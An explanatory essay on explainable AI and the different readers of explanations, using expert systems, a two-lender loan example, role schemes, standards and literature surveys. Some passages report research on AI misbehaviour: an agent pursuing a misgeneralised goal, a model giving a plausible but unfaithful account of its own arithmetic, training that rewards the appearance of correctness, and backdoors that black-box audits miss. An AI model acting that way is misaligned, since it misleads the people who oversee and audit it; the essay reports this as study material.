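# Who an explanation of an AI system is for: end users, affected people, regulators, developers and auditors

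## Why an explanation of an AI system needs a named reader

An explanation of an AI system describes why the system produced a particular output or how it produces outputs in general. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that develops methods for giving people such explanations, and it became prominent from about 2016. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) attribute the interest in XAI to the growing complexity of machine-learning models, their increasing use in real-world systems and new laws on citizens' rights over data processing.

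People who ask for an explanation of an AI system need it for different purposes. When a hospital uses a model to recommend treatments, the doctor is an end user, who works with the model's output and has to decide whether to follow it. The patient is an affected person, whose treatment depends partly on a model they may never see. A developer, who builds or repairs the model, wants to know why it confuses two diseases. An auditor, who may work inside or outside the company, wants to know whether the company's claims about the model are true. Each of them is a reader, which here means any person, body or program that receives an explanation and has to use it.

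Tomsett and colleagues distinguish an explanation, the information a system provides, from an interpretation, the understanding someone gains from it. By these definitions, an accurate and complete explanation can still yield no understanding if its reader cannot use what it contains. They therefore ask to whom a system is interpretable.

### Why a trained model has no readable list of reasons

When a programmer writes a credit check by hand, anyone who reads code can find the reasons for its decisions, such as a line that refuses any applicant with two unpaid bills. Most current AI systems are instead trained on examples, a process described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science. The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units, or "neurons", joined by connections that each have a numerical strength, or "weight". Developers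 feed it examples, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve it. The largest models go through billions or trillions of examples. In an image model, training may lead the first layers to detect edges and the deeper ones to detect faces, without anyone specifying those features.

After training, the developer has a very large collection of numbers, none of them labelled "two unpaid bills". Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that a model's strategies "arrive inscrutable to us" and that the company does not understand how models do most of what they do. So developers have no readable version that they keep from the public. Somebody has to construct the explanation and choose what to leave out.

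### Expert systems and the trace that failed two readers

Even AI systems built from readable rules had to be explained to different readers for different reasons. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, AI researchers built expert systems, programs that applied rules from human specialists in fields such as medicine and geology. These programs could print a trace of the rules they had applied. Preece, Harborne and colleagues recall in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) that the builders soon found that developers needed explanations for testing, while end users needed them before they would trust the advice.

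MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on antimicrobial drugs, used the same rules to explain itself to its developers and to physicians. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the 1984 book on the project, explanation began as a debugging aid. The researcher Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP, the system's programming language. The team then realised that the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician, and wrote a translator. Later versions let the user type WHY repeatedly to climb the chain of reasoning, and HOW to go down its branches. When the team later surveyed 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. The survey is evidence of what physicians wanted, but not of whether the explanations improved anyone's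 prescribing.

In 1981, Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* showed the limits of using a translated debugging record, or trace, as a medical explanation. Its example was a program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. Too much digitalis is poisonous, and some conditions make patients more sensitive to it. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid condition, the trace showed that the program had added myxedema to the "present and correctable conditions", removed it from the "degradable conditions", set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added myxedema to the "reasons of reduction". It contained no direct statement that the program was about to lower the dose. Apart from setting the factor to 0.67, the steps only keep a record of why the dose was cut. The computer needs that record, but Swartout thought these steps more likely to confuse a physician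 than to enlighten one.

It also cannot give the medical reason for doing so. The programmer used that knowledge to write the program, but the program runs without it. In informal trials in 1979, a user asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction, and Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.

Developers also had trouble with traces, which Preece and colleagues describe as often complex and hard to interpret. End users could not recognise the program's reasoning as something a specialist would do. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) concluded that a system must be able to tailor its explanations to its users' needs and characteristics. Other researchers began rebuilding the rule bases so that the reasoning would look familiar to experts, but Preece and colleagues add that the expert-system boom was effectively over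 by then.

### Four kinds of explanation

With a trained model there are no rules to print, and researchers have to get at its reasons by other means.

Feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to the output. Preece and colleagues show an example from a program that classifies traffic-camera pictures as congested or clear. A saliency map laid over the photograph colours red the regions that counted most towards "congested". Red on a queue of cars may reassure an operator, while a developer who sees red on the sky has a fault to look for. The map came from LIME, a widely used tool that builds a simple approximation of the model around a single input, so the colours describe the model itself only indirectly.

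A counterfactual explanation shows what change to the input would have changed the output. A bank might tell an unsuccessful loan applicant that their application would have passed with £2,000 less debt. This addresses the question Tomsett and colleagues expect an applicant to ask, which is how to get a lower risk score, but it doesn't show how the model weighed everything else. Tomsett and colleagues also point out that a lender may hesitate to reveal too much for fear that applicants will game the system.

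Another approach is to show the input beside similar past cases. For the traffic camera, Preece and colleagues put the new photograph between two training images, one the model rated slightly less likely to show congestion and one it rated slightly more likely. An operator can compare the three by eye, without statistics. Specialists have traditionally liked such explanations, but when the past cases are people, one person's explanation may expose another person's record.

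Inspecting internals means examining the activity inside a model while it works. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal activity that represented "Dallas is in Texas", followed by a separate connection from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas activity with the activity for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This change is stronger evidence than the observed activity alone, because it shows that the answer depended on the intermediate step. In 2018, Preece and colleagues saw no prospect of intelligible reasoning traces at the level of individual neurons. Anthropic's method partly avoids this problem by working with larger patterns of activity. However, it captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and a person needed a few hours to understand the result for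 a prompt of tens of words.

### Scope, truth and access

A local explanation accounts for one output, and a global explanation accounts for the whole model. Preece and colleagues give the example of a wildlife camera that recognises gorillas. A saliency map can show that the model classified one photograph by the animal's features. Someone who fears that the program will label a human a gorilla needs evidence from many photographs of humans, which a map of one gorilla photograph cannot provide.

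An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and plausible if it convinces people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls it dangerous to conflate the two. A text generator that has learned from human explanations can produce convincing reasons that may have nothing to do with the model's decision. Anthropic found an example of this when Claude added 36 and 59. Claude said it had used the school method of carrying the one, but the researchers found two parallel paths inside the model, one that approximated the sum and one that worked out its last digit. Claude's account correctly describes a way to add, so a reader has no reason to doubt it.

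The same question arises over chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Anthropic's researchers found internal steps that matched the written ones when a problem involved the square root of 0.64, but sometimes found no evidence of the claimed calculation when it involved the cosine of a large number. Such comparisons are laborious and have no settled substitute, and a reader without tools to inspect the model can judge only whether the text is plausible. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly and rely on proxies, whose results can vary with the task and the model.

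The tools a reader can use to study a model depend on their access to it. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and study the outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the weights and internal activity and train the model further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) also describes "outside-the-box" access to background material such as training data, source code, documentation and the company's own test results. The paper argues that queries can never cover all possible inputs and are unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden triggers for bad behaviour. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

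*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that an auditor should have, because it gives concrete evidence of how the particular system under audit behaves in practice. The two papers conflict less than it may seem, because queries show what a model does with the inputs tried, but not what it would do with others, or why.

### Training target and learned objective

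The training target is the quantity that developers choose to reward in training. The learned objective is what the trained model's behaviour is directed at, and it can differ from the training target. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of such a difference, the best known in a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging enemies and obstacles with skill.

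Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a new setting scores low on the intended reward, *R*, but still appears to optimise some reward, *R′*. More exactly, the trajectories *τ* that it produces there satisfy *p*_agt(*τ*) > *p*_dev(*τ*) on average, where *p*_agt is the probability of a trajectory if the system is an agent pursuing some reward, and *p*_dev is its probability if the system is an unoptimised mechanism. On the training levels, "reach the coin" and "move right" called for the same behaviour, so watching the agent there could not have shown which goal it had learned. A true local explanation of a single jump, such as that there was an obstacle ahead, would not have shown this either.

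Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect them everywhere. But the learned objective is still inferred from behaviour. Langosco and colleagues concede that the agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, and it took further experiments to favour "move right" over this explanation.

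*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) extends the concern from video-game agents to language models that plan and use tools. It warns that training on feedback may reward the appearance of correctness, and that during a long task even a small gap between the intended and learned objectives can affect many actions before anyone detects it. Rewarding the appearance of correctness sets the wrong target, a fault that CoinRun did not have, since the coin was the right target but the agent learned another. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) connects goal misgeneralisation with emergent misalignment, a later finding that further training on a narrow domain, such as harmful advice, produces a language model that misbehaves broadly.

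### Three claims and four questions

One way to divide the subject is to assign explainable AI to laypeople and institutions, and safety to specialists. This division rests on three claims, each of which could be true or false regardless of the others.

The claim that explainable AI was meant for lay and institutional readers, such as doctors, customers and regulators, can be tested against what researchers and their funders wrote. Preece and colleagues complicate the claim, since they say developers have their own motive, to verify how a system is working.

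The claim about use is that explainable AI served those readers. A method's stated purpose is weak evidence for this, because a method can reach people it wasn't designed for. MYCIN's debugging command was eventually shown to physicians, and a tool for customers could just as well end up with engineers. The relevant evidence is who used the methods and what they did as a result.

According to the claim about safety, a developer or auditor must be able to check what a system is optimising. That could mean the training target, which the developer can look up and an auditor with the right documents can read. It could also mean the learned objective, which nobody has written down, so checking it requires experiments, such as moving the coin, or inspection of the system's internals. Neither check rules out all harm, because a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation can harm a patient even if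 the model's objective is exactly the one its developer wanted.

Any particular case can bear on these claims once four questions have answers:

1. Who reads the explanation?
2. What does that reader have to decide?
3. What access does the reader have to the system?
4. How could anyone tell that the explanation served?

A reader's satisfaction is weak evidence that an explanation served them, because a plausible explanation can satisfy whether or not it is faithful to the system. A better test is the decision that follows, such as whether a loan applicant who paid off £2,000 of debt because of the explanation then got the loan, or whether a doctor accepted the system's sound recommendations and rejected the faulty ones. Auditors and regulators have a harder time finding such a test, because a system with no fault and a system with a well-hidden one may produce the same reassuring explanation.

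## One loan application explained to six kinds of reader

A lender may use a machine-learning model to estimate the chance that a loan applicant will default, and then adjust the amount or the interest rate, or refuse the loan. Tomsett and colleagues use this scenario to ask who would want an explanation of the model, and why. They define six roles, which divide end users, affected people, developers and auditors more finely. One person can hold several roles. For example, a driver with a navigation app operates the system, decides which route to take and is affected by the result.

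### The six roles

Creators build the system. They may be the lender's own engineers or an outside company. Tomsett and colleagues distinguish the people who do the work from the owner of the intellectual property. The engineers want to improve the model's performance, which can mean accuracy, lower bias, efficiency or safety. To do this, they need explanations of the model's outputs and "transparency", which the paper defines as information about the system's internal workings and training data.

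Operators enter the data and receive the output. For a loan, they are the employees who deal with customers, and they want to be sure they have given the model the right inputs. An explanation that shows which inputs counted most could help an operator notice a monthly salary entered as annual income. Executors use the output to make decisions. Tomsett and colleagues give this role to more senior employees, who set the rules that turn a score into an offer, while the employee at the counter only passes on the result. Executors need explanations that help them make good decisions, but they have little use for details of the model's internals.

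The applicant is the decision-subject, who may want to challenge the decision or find out what to change before applying again. Data-subjects are people whose records trained the model, such as earlier borrowers, and they may not know that the lender used their data. They don't see the model's outputs, so an explanation of an output is no use to them. They may want to know what would happen if the lender deleted their record, which depends on the type of model. A nearest-neighbour model compares each applicant with stored records, so it changes as soon as the lender deletes one, whereas a neural network's weights don't change until someone retrains it.

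Examiners audit, test or investigate the system. In the loan example, they are staff of the financial regulator and the financial ombudsman. The paper lists them under a second "Executors" heading, evidently a slip for "Examiners". To judge a past refusal, they need the explanation as it stood at the time, so the lender must store it with the decision or be able to regenerate it exactly. Examiners may also want to change details of the old application to see whether the decision changes. For this, the lender must still be able to run the model as it was, which Tomsett and colleagues warn could be very costly when a model updates continuously.

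### Who decides what the others see

Some of these readers want information that others would rather withhold. Suppose an applicant learns the income at which a lender's model would accept them. They might find a better-paid job, which also makes them more likely to repay. Or they might ask their employer to bring forward next year's bonus, which raises this year's income enough to qualify without making them more likely to repay. The explanation helps with both, but the lender has reason to worry only about the bonus.

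Tomsett and colleagues expect the system's owner to decide how much each role can see. They suggest that an owner could withhold comparisons with past customers to protect those customers' privacy, or limit information about the system's internals to protect its own intellectual property. Both reasons are legitimate, but the arrangement also lets a lender control what its critics can find out, except where the law gives them a right to more.

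### Two lenders with one explanation

A lender can leave a lot out of an explanation without saying anything false. In an invented example, two lenders score applicants on annual income, in thousands of euros, and the number of missed payments on earlier debts. Both refuse anyone who scores below 50.

Lender A wants borrowers to repay on time:

score = 50 + 2(income − 30) − 10(missed payments)

Lender B wants to earn late fees, so it looks for people who pay late:

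score = 50 + 2(income − 30) + 6(missed payments)

| Applicant | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Income 20, no missed payments | 50 − 20 − 0 = 30, refusal | 50 − 20 + 0 = 30, refusal |
| Income 32, two missed payments | 50 + 4 − 20 = 34, refusal | 50 + 4 + 12 = 66, loan |

The applicant with an income of 20 asks why the application was refused. Both lenders can give a feature attribution that uses an income of 30 and no missed payments as the baseline. It shows that income took 20 points off the score and missed payments had no effect. Both can also say that an income of 30 would have been enough, which is a counterfactual explanation. These explanations are faithful because they match what each formula computed, but they don't show the applicant that lender B favours people who pay late. The other applicant's result at lender B reveals this, but that applicant got the loan and so has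 little reason to ask why.

Lender B also had a choice of faithful explanations. An attribution that started from an average applicant, with an income of 30 and one missed payment for example, would have shown that a clean payment record lowered the applicant's score by six points. At lender A, the same record would have raised it by ten. Lender B could also have truthfully said that it would have granted the loan if the applicant had missed four payments, because the score would then have been 54. All of these explanations, including the uninformative ones, would pass a test of faithfulness.

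An examiner who can query both models could find the difference quickly. With an income of 32 and no missed payments, both scores are 54. Two missed payments lower lender A's score to 34 and raise lender B's to 66. But a real model may have hundreds of interacting inputs, and the examiner would have to think of varying the right one.

Even then, the examiner would know that missed payments raise the score, but not why. A lender that wanted only repayment could arrive at lender B's formula by accident. Suppose its staff had for years accepted applicants with missed payments only after long interviews, so the few they accepted repaid unusually well. A model trained on those records to predict repayment could learn to treat missed payments as a good sign. This lender would have used a training target that lender A might also have chosen, and it would be glad to learn of the fault. To determine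 whether the formula was accidental or intended, the examiner needs to know what the developer rewarded in training, which neither applicant's explanation includes.

### Verification, validation and the learned objective

In a second paper from 2018, the same five researchers, Preece and colleagues, sorted people by motive into four communities. Developers want explanations for testing and debugging. Theorists want to understand how neural networks work, whether or not that leads to a product. Ethicists, who include lawyers, journalists and politicians as well as computer scientists, want assurance that a system is fair and accountable. Users want help deciding how to act on an output. This scheme separates theorists from developers, whom the six roles lump together as creators, but it is coarser elsewhere. In its example of an insurance company, the employee who uses the tool, the company's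 director and the clients are all users.

Preece and colleagues then borrow a distinction from software engineering between verification, which checks whether the developers built the system right, and validation, which checks whether they built the right system. The paper associates verification with developers and theorists, and with methods that look inside the model. It associates validation with users and ethicists, who care more about what the system does and can often work with explanations made after the fact. The researchers admit they may be over-generalising.

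Lender B's formula would pass verification, since it computes the score its engineers intended. Whether it is the right system depends on who is judging it, and a regulator would probably disagree with the lender's directors.

Checking a learned objective doesn't fit neatly into either validation or verification. It is closer to validation, because it concerns what the system will do in situations beyond the tests. But outputs may not settle the question. The CoinRun agent collected the coin reliably as long as the coin stayed at the end of the level, so an examiner may need the tools for looking inside a system that Preece and colleagues associate with verification. Verification needs a specification to compare the system with. Preece and colleagues wrote that how to formally specify the intended behaviour of a deep neural network was an open question, and nobody writes a specification for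 an objective they didn't intend the model to learn.

Their paper uses the term "unknown knowns" for facts outside a system's scope that people elsewhere know. The interviews in the accidental version of lender B are an example. Long-serving staff remember them, but the training data does not record them, and an engineer would not find them by studying the model's weights.

### Knowledge and goals in place of roles

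*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) argues that role schemes also fail to separate what people know from what they need. An auditor might want as detailed a view of the model as its creator has but lack the creator's training in machine learning. A doctor and a patient may both be "consumers" of a model's output but need quite different explanations of it.

Suresh and colleagues therefore describe readers by three kinds of knowledge: formal knowledge from study, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from experience. Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider social setting. They list readers' needs separately, at three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. The middle level has seven objectives, such as debugging a model, complying with regulations or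 contesting a decision. The lowest level has five tasks, such as judging whether a single prediction is reliable, and one task can serve several objectives.

This makes it easier to see what someone outside the usual roles could contribute. For example, a debt adviser might notice that lender B keeps accepting clients with missed payments. The adviser may know nothing about machine learning, but has seen many lending decisions, while each applicant has seen only one. In the six-role scheme, the adviser becomes an examiner only by starting an investigation. Suresh and colleagues would say the adviser has personal knowledge of lending, and they expect lawyers, judges and activists, as well as applicants, to want to contest decisions.

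They also object to the usual content of loan explanations. Telling an applicant that $3,000 more income would have secured the loan leaves it to the applicant to change. They think evidence that the model behaves in a discriminatory or arbitrary way could be much more useful to someone in a redlined neighbourhood, where lenders have long refused mortgages. Lender B's counterfactual has a similar weakness because it directs the applicant's attention to their salary and away from the formula.

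The researchers tested their vocabulary on 58 papers on interpretability. Debugging or improving a model came up in 21 of them, contesting a decision in seven and understanding the use of one's own data in six. The papers on contesting decisions and on data use mostly made a legal case for these needs rather than building methods to meet them. The researchers chose the papers themselves, partly by following citations, so the counts are only a rough guide to the field.

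Some papers treated explanations as a way to persuade the user. Suresh and colleagues left persuasion out of their framework because their list covers what readers want, and the need to persuade comes from the company that deploys the system. This choice is consistent, but it means the framework cannot describe why lender B prefers one true explanation to another.

### Measuring transparency for each reader

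The engineering association IEEE has a technical standard that treats different kinds of reader separately. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which covers robots and software such as loan recommendation systems. The draft sets transparency levels from 0 to 5 separately for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. It leaves out developers because they are among the people who have to apply the standard. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* lists the same five groups for the finished version, IEEE 7001-2021.

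Winfield and colleagues give simplified versions of two of the scales, for robots. For an end user, level 1 is a manual that sets out how the robot will behave. Level 3 adds a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 one that answers "what would you do if … ?" An accident investigator gets a recording of the robot's surroundings at level 1 and a time-stamped log of its sensor inputs, commands and movements at level 2. By level 4 the log must also contain the reasons for the robot's high-level decisions. The scales are independent, so a product can score high for investigators and low for users. Compliance requires only level 1 for a single group, so Winfield and colleagues consider a bare claim of compliance misleading.

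The difference between levels 3 and 4 would matter a lot at the two invented lenders. An applicant with an income of 20 who asked for the reason would get the same answer from both. If they could ask what would have happened with two missed payments, they would learn that lender A's score would drop to 10 and lender B's would rise to 42. Both scores still mean refusal, but most people would be suspicious of a score that rises because of missed payments.

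But the standard may not give the applicant that function. None of its five groups is for people a system makes decisions about. An applicant who dealt with the system directly might count as a user. Otherwise they would presumably belong to the general public. Under the draft, a system should identify itself to the public as a machine, give warnings and provide information about the data it collects.

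The draft also requires information to be honest, meaning neither false nor deceptive. Lender B's counterfactual is not false, but whether it is deceptive depends on what the applicant wanted to know. The standard's drafters had similar trouble. Winfield and colleagues report that it was sometimes hard to foresee why a group would want transparency, and hard to decide what to require without knowing that purpose.

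### Separate explanations or one record

Wallis and Shortliffe concluded in the era of expert systems that explanations should suit their users. Lender B could follow this advice by giving applicants the income counterfactual, its engineers the formula and its directors a forecast of late fees. Each explanation would be true and suit its reader, but nobody outside the company could put them together. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, favour matching explanations to readers but warn that developers and auditors typically get rich access to a model while applicants and patients often get vague rationales.

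*Explanation for Whom?* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a single record instead. It begins with a developer and a regulator who study the same feature-attribution plot and disagree about whether it explains anything. The usual criteria for explanations, such as faithfulness and stability, concern how an explanation relates to the model and have little to do with the question someone came to ask. The paper proposes "hospitality" as an alternative. A hospitable record gives a marked answer to each of several legitimate questions about one decision and shows where the answers diverge.

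For the applicant with an income of 20, lender B's record might show both that an income of 30 would have secured the loan and that missed payments would have raised the score. Someone who had asked only about income would see both, which is an advantage over separate explanations. But somebody has to decide which questions are legitimate, and a lender with that power could leave out the one about missed payments. A fuller record also makes it easier for applicants to game the score. Because the record covers a single decision, it can at best raise a suspicion about what the model is optimising, and confirming that suspicion would take many decisions.

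Preece and colleagues suggested something similar in 2018, an "explanation object" with three linked layers. The first layer traces an output to the model's internal states. The second justifies the output by connecting it to the input, and the third offers assurance, with reference to a policy, that the system does the right thing more generally. For a loan, the first layer could hold the terms of the formula and the second the statement that income was too low. The third could be a set of test applications showing that missed payments never raise a score, which lender B could not honestly supply. In this design, though, each reader unpacks the part they need. The applicant could stop at the second layer, while the regulator could go on to the third and find the failed test.

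### Safety testers in the 2018 scheme

Besides customers and regulators, these schemes include readers concerned with safety. Tomsett and colleagues' examiners include people who test a system for compliance and safety, "hopefully" before deployment, by examining outputs it might produce in future. Tomsett and colleagues also list safety among the qualities creators may want to improve, citing early work on AI safety. The IEEE draft includes safety certifiers, who at the higher levels may need source code and details of the training data.

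The 2018 paper is less specific about how the examiner would work. It recommends both explanations and transparency. It also describes repeated "what-if" queries, which could expose lender B but cannot cover every possible input to a large model. It gives no procedure for finding out what a trained model's behaviour is directed at. A lender also has an examiner only while somebody is inspecting its system.

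Examiners do not always get the newer tools for inspecting a model's internals either. Dhar and colleagues divide readers into developers, operators, subjects and validators. Validators are auditors and compliance officers who assess fairness, robustness and compliance with regulations. In a table that matches methods to readers, Dhar and colleagues pair two of the newer tools with developers alone. One is circuit tracing, which follows the steps of a computation inside a model. The other is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features for people or programs to label. The table matches validators with feature attribution and counterfactuals, the two kinds of explanation that lender B could give without revealing its aim.

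Dhar and colleagues call these pairings starting points and accept that validators may also need to understand a model's internal mechanisms. They note that methods for studying those mechanisms require full access to the model, which is not always feasible when its developer keeps it closed.

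## Whom explainable AI was written for and who used it

A list of roles shows who might want an explanation, but not whether researchers had those people in mind or whether those people ever received one. Researchers and funders state their aims in writing, but evidence of use has to come from the organisations that run the models.

### The intended reader

In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI (XAI). The call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), identified its target as an end user who depends on an AI system's decisions and so needs to understand the reasons for them. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) repeated this while the programme was under way.

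These end users were professionals, not members of the public. DARPA's examples were an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's recommendations to investigate and a test operator deciding how to use an autonomous system on future missions. Both would be experts at their own jobs but not in machine learning.

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, describe two cultures in the field of explainable AI (XAI). BLUE XAI is for people who use a model or receive its decisions, such as a bank's customers or a hospital's patients. They read explanations while the model is in use and need them to be simple. Work in this culture focuses on responsible models, the law, trust and ethics. RED XAI is for people with technical knowledge who train, debug or audit a model, and who mostly read explanations during training. They can cope with complicated explanations but need them to be faithful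 to the model and to give them something to act on. RED stands for research, explore and debug. The colours also come from computer security, where a blue team defends a system and a red team attacks it to find its weaknesses.

Biecek and Samek imagine a model that estimates people's risk of dying from Covid-19 so that officials can decide who gets a vaccine first. A patient or doctor would want to know whether to trust the estimate. A developer would want to know where the model goes wrong, and a medical researcher might study the model to learn about the disease, which was new at the time.

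Biecek and Samek think the field has neglected RED XAI, and they cite review papers as evidence. They searched Google Scholar for highly cited reviews from the previous year and discuss eleven by name, one of which dates from 2022. Six deal mainly with trust, fairness, users' rights or readers without technical training, three with how to evaluate explanations, and only two with finding flaws in models.

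This is weak evidence that the field had lay readers in mind. Biecek and Samek were writing a position paper arguing for a change of direction, and they give no search terms, citation threshold or rule for assigning a review to one culture or the other. People writing reviews will naturally mention patients and borrowers to show why the subject matters, whatever the methods are good for. Biecek and Samek also suggest that RED work might look scarcer than it is because a company may keep a better way of debugging its models secret from competitors, whereas an explanation for customers becomes public as soon as customers see it.

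Methods are also hard to assign to one culture. LIME, the tool behind the traffic-camera map, appeared in a 2016 paper whose title, "Why Should I Trust You?", sounds BLUE. Biecek and Samek cite the paper, which includes a picture of a husky that the model misclassified, as an influential example of RED thinking. DARPA cited the same paper as a promising direction for a programme aimed at end users. Biecek and Samek allow for a "Purple XAI" of methods that serve both developers and users.

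Some methods may have been developed with no particular reader in mind. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) describes a familiar kind of paper that opens with the need for explanations, for the sake of trust, transparency or finding bugs, then moves on to theorems and code, and ends with pictures that look just as one would expect. Such a paper leaves out who would use the method and for what. Freiesleben and König chose not to single out individual papers, so it is hard to tell how common the problem is. But an introduction that mentions both trust and debugging is weak evidence that the researchers were thinking of either the people who need to trust a system or the people who debug it.

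### Too many user studies or too few

Researchers who write explanations for lay readers could be expected to test them on lay readers, but Biecek and Samek complain that reviewers ask for user studies too often, making it difficult to publish advanced tools meant only for expert developers. If a developer uses an explanation to check a model before release, the end user will never see it, so the end user's opinion of it doesn't matter. Researchers may also test the wrong people. A method for experienced radiologists could look useless, or misleadingly good, when medical students try it. Biecek and Samek would judge a method by whether it measurably benefits the people it is meant for.

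Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) make the opposite complaint in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and found 18,254 papers and preprints on explainable or interpretable AI. Of these, 253 contained terms that suggested human evaluation, such as "user interview" or "human feedback". Three people scored each of the 253, judging 16 to be off topic and finding no human evaluation in another 109. The remaining 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had some form of human study.

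This figure depends heavily on the wording of the search, so it may not contradict Biecek and Samek's complaint that reviewers insisted on user studies. A paper counted only if its title or abstract contained a word such as "user" or "human" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The list did not include "study" or "participants", so an abstract that said "we ran a user study with 40 participants" would not have matched. Neither would "we tested the method on 12 radiologists". The search would also have missed any experiment described only in the body of a paper. Nobody read the other 18,001 papers to see how many contained a user study.

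Suh and colleagues pointed out that even if they had undercounted tenfold, the share would be only 7%. Other reviews they cite found higher shares. Meike Nauta and colleagues found that about one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences had evaluated a method with users. Lindsay Wells and Tomasz Bednarz found at least some user testing in eight of 25 papers on explanations for reinforcement learning. Neither sample represents the whole field, but both suggest that 0.7% is far too low and that most papers include no test on people.

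Suh and colleagues accept that some of the 18,254 papers don't need a broad human study, including some that present tools for developers and some by scientists who use explanations to make discoveries. They think such papers are a small minority. Biecek and Samek's reading of the reviews would fit with that, though neither team counted such cases.

Not all of the 128 papers that did involve people are good evidence either. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part. Many recruited college students to try out explanations meant for pilots, doctors or cybersecurity experts, and some relied on two or three specialists. Even favourable answers in many of the papers would be little reason to show an explanation to a patient, because people were only asked whether they found the output explainable, or to compare it with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors.

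Freiesleben and König offer a way to settle part of the dispute. They count "Every XAI paper needs human studies" among the field's misconceptions, because deciding what counts as an explanation at all requires conceptual analysis and mathematics. Deciding whether an explanation is good for a particular reader does require a properly designed study of people. Researchers who claim to help a particular group, such as patients or developers, therefore need evidence from that group.

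DARPA planned from the start to test explanations on users. Gunning and Aha describe experiments in which people would do a task with full explanations, with partial ones, with none, or with a standard system that could not explain itself. The researchers were to measure how well people did the task, whether they trusted the system appropriately, and how satisfied they were. Slides from July 2021 on the website of the US National Academies report 12,700 participants in the programme's user studies, 1,900 of them supervised. That total doesn't show how many were analysts or operators, or whether anyone later used the tools at work.

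### Researchers as their own readers

Suh and colleagues took their scoring rule from a much smaller survey in *Explainable AI* by Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), whose subtitle warns of "inmates running the asylum". The phrase comes from a book by the software designer Alan Cooper, who argued that programmers left in charge of design make software that suits themselves rather than their customers. Miller and colleagues thought that most AI researchers were doing the same with explanations, and that because researchers understood the models best, they were badly placed to judge what would make sense to anyone else.

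For evidence, Miller and colleagues took the 23 papers on the reading list of a 2017 workshop on XAI. They set one aside because it was a survey of cognitive science and judged five others to be off topic. Of the remaining 17, 11 cited no relevant research on how people explain things to one another. The question of testing on people applied to 14 of the 17, and four of those had done it. Suh and colleagues report that none of the 23 papers included empirical testing, which doesn't match the table in the original survey. Miller and colleagues called their survey merely illustrative, and a list of 23 papers can't establish much, but the list does come from the XAI community, since the workshop's organisers had asked people to send in papers.

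The research that Miller and colleagues wanted the field to use helps to show what explanations might look like when researchers write them for themselves. When people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened instead of something else they had expected. An applicant might want to know why the bank turned them down but accepted a colleague on the same salary. A chart that scores every input does not answer this, although an engineer could find it very useful. People also rarely want every cause of an event and are content with one or two that matter to them.

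Researchers who follow the psychology of explanation too closely could please lay readers without serving them. Miller and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred simple explanations to more probable ones, and they report that the truth of a cause is not the most important thing people look for in an explanation. Freiesleben and König worry that a researcher who adjusts explanations until they look intuitive may persuade people to trust the model without telling them what it does.

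Miller and colleagues are closer to Biecek and Samek than they appear. They did not want every paper to include an experiment on people and accepted simpler substitutes, especially early in a method's development. Miller and colleagues wanted explanations for ordinary users to succeed, whereas Biecek and Samek see a larger opportunity in tools for experts. All of them would agree that methods for laypeople and engineers need different designs.

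### The readers inside companies

Miller and colleagues studied published research but not how organisations used it. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), and believed they were the first to study this use. Their findings describe practice before chatbots were in wide use.

In the first of two sets of interviews, Fiddler Labs, which sells software for explaining models, spoke to about twenty data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanations. Most had trouble finding out why a model did badly on certain inputs. Several worried that the data would change after release and the model would no longer suit it. They also had other readers of explanations in mind. One company wanted to give customers the reasons for its underwriting decisions, and another needed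 to respond to complaints. Financial companies had to get every model through an internal audit to satisfy their regulators.

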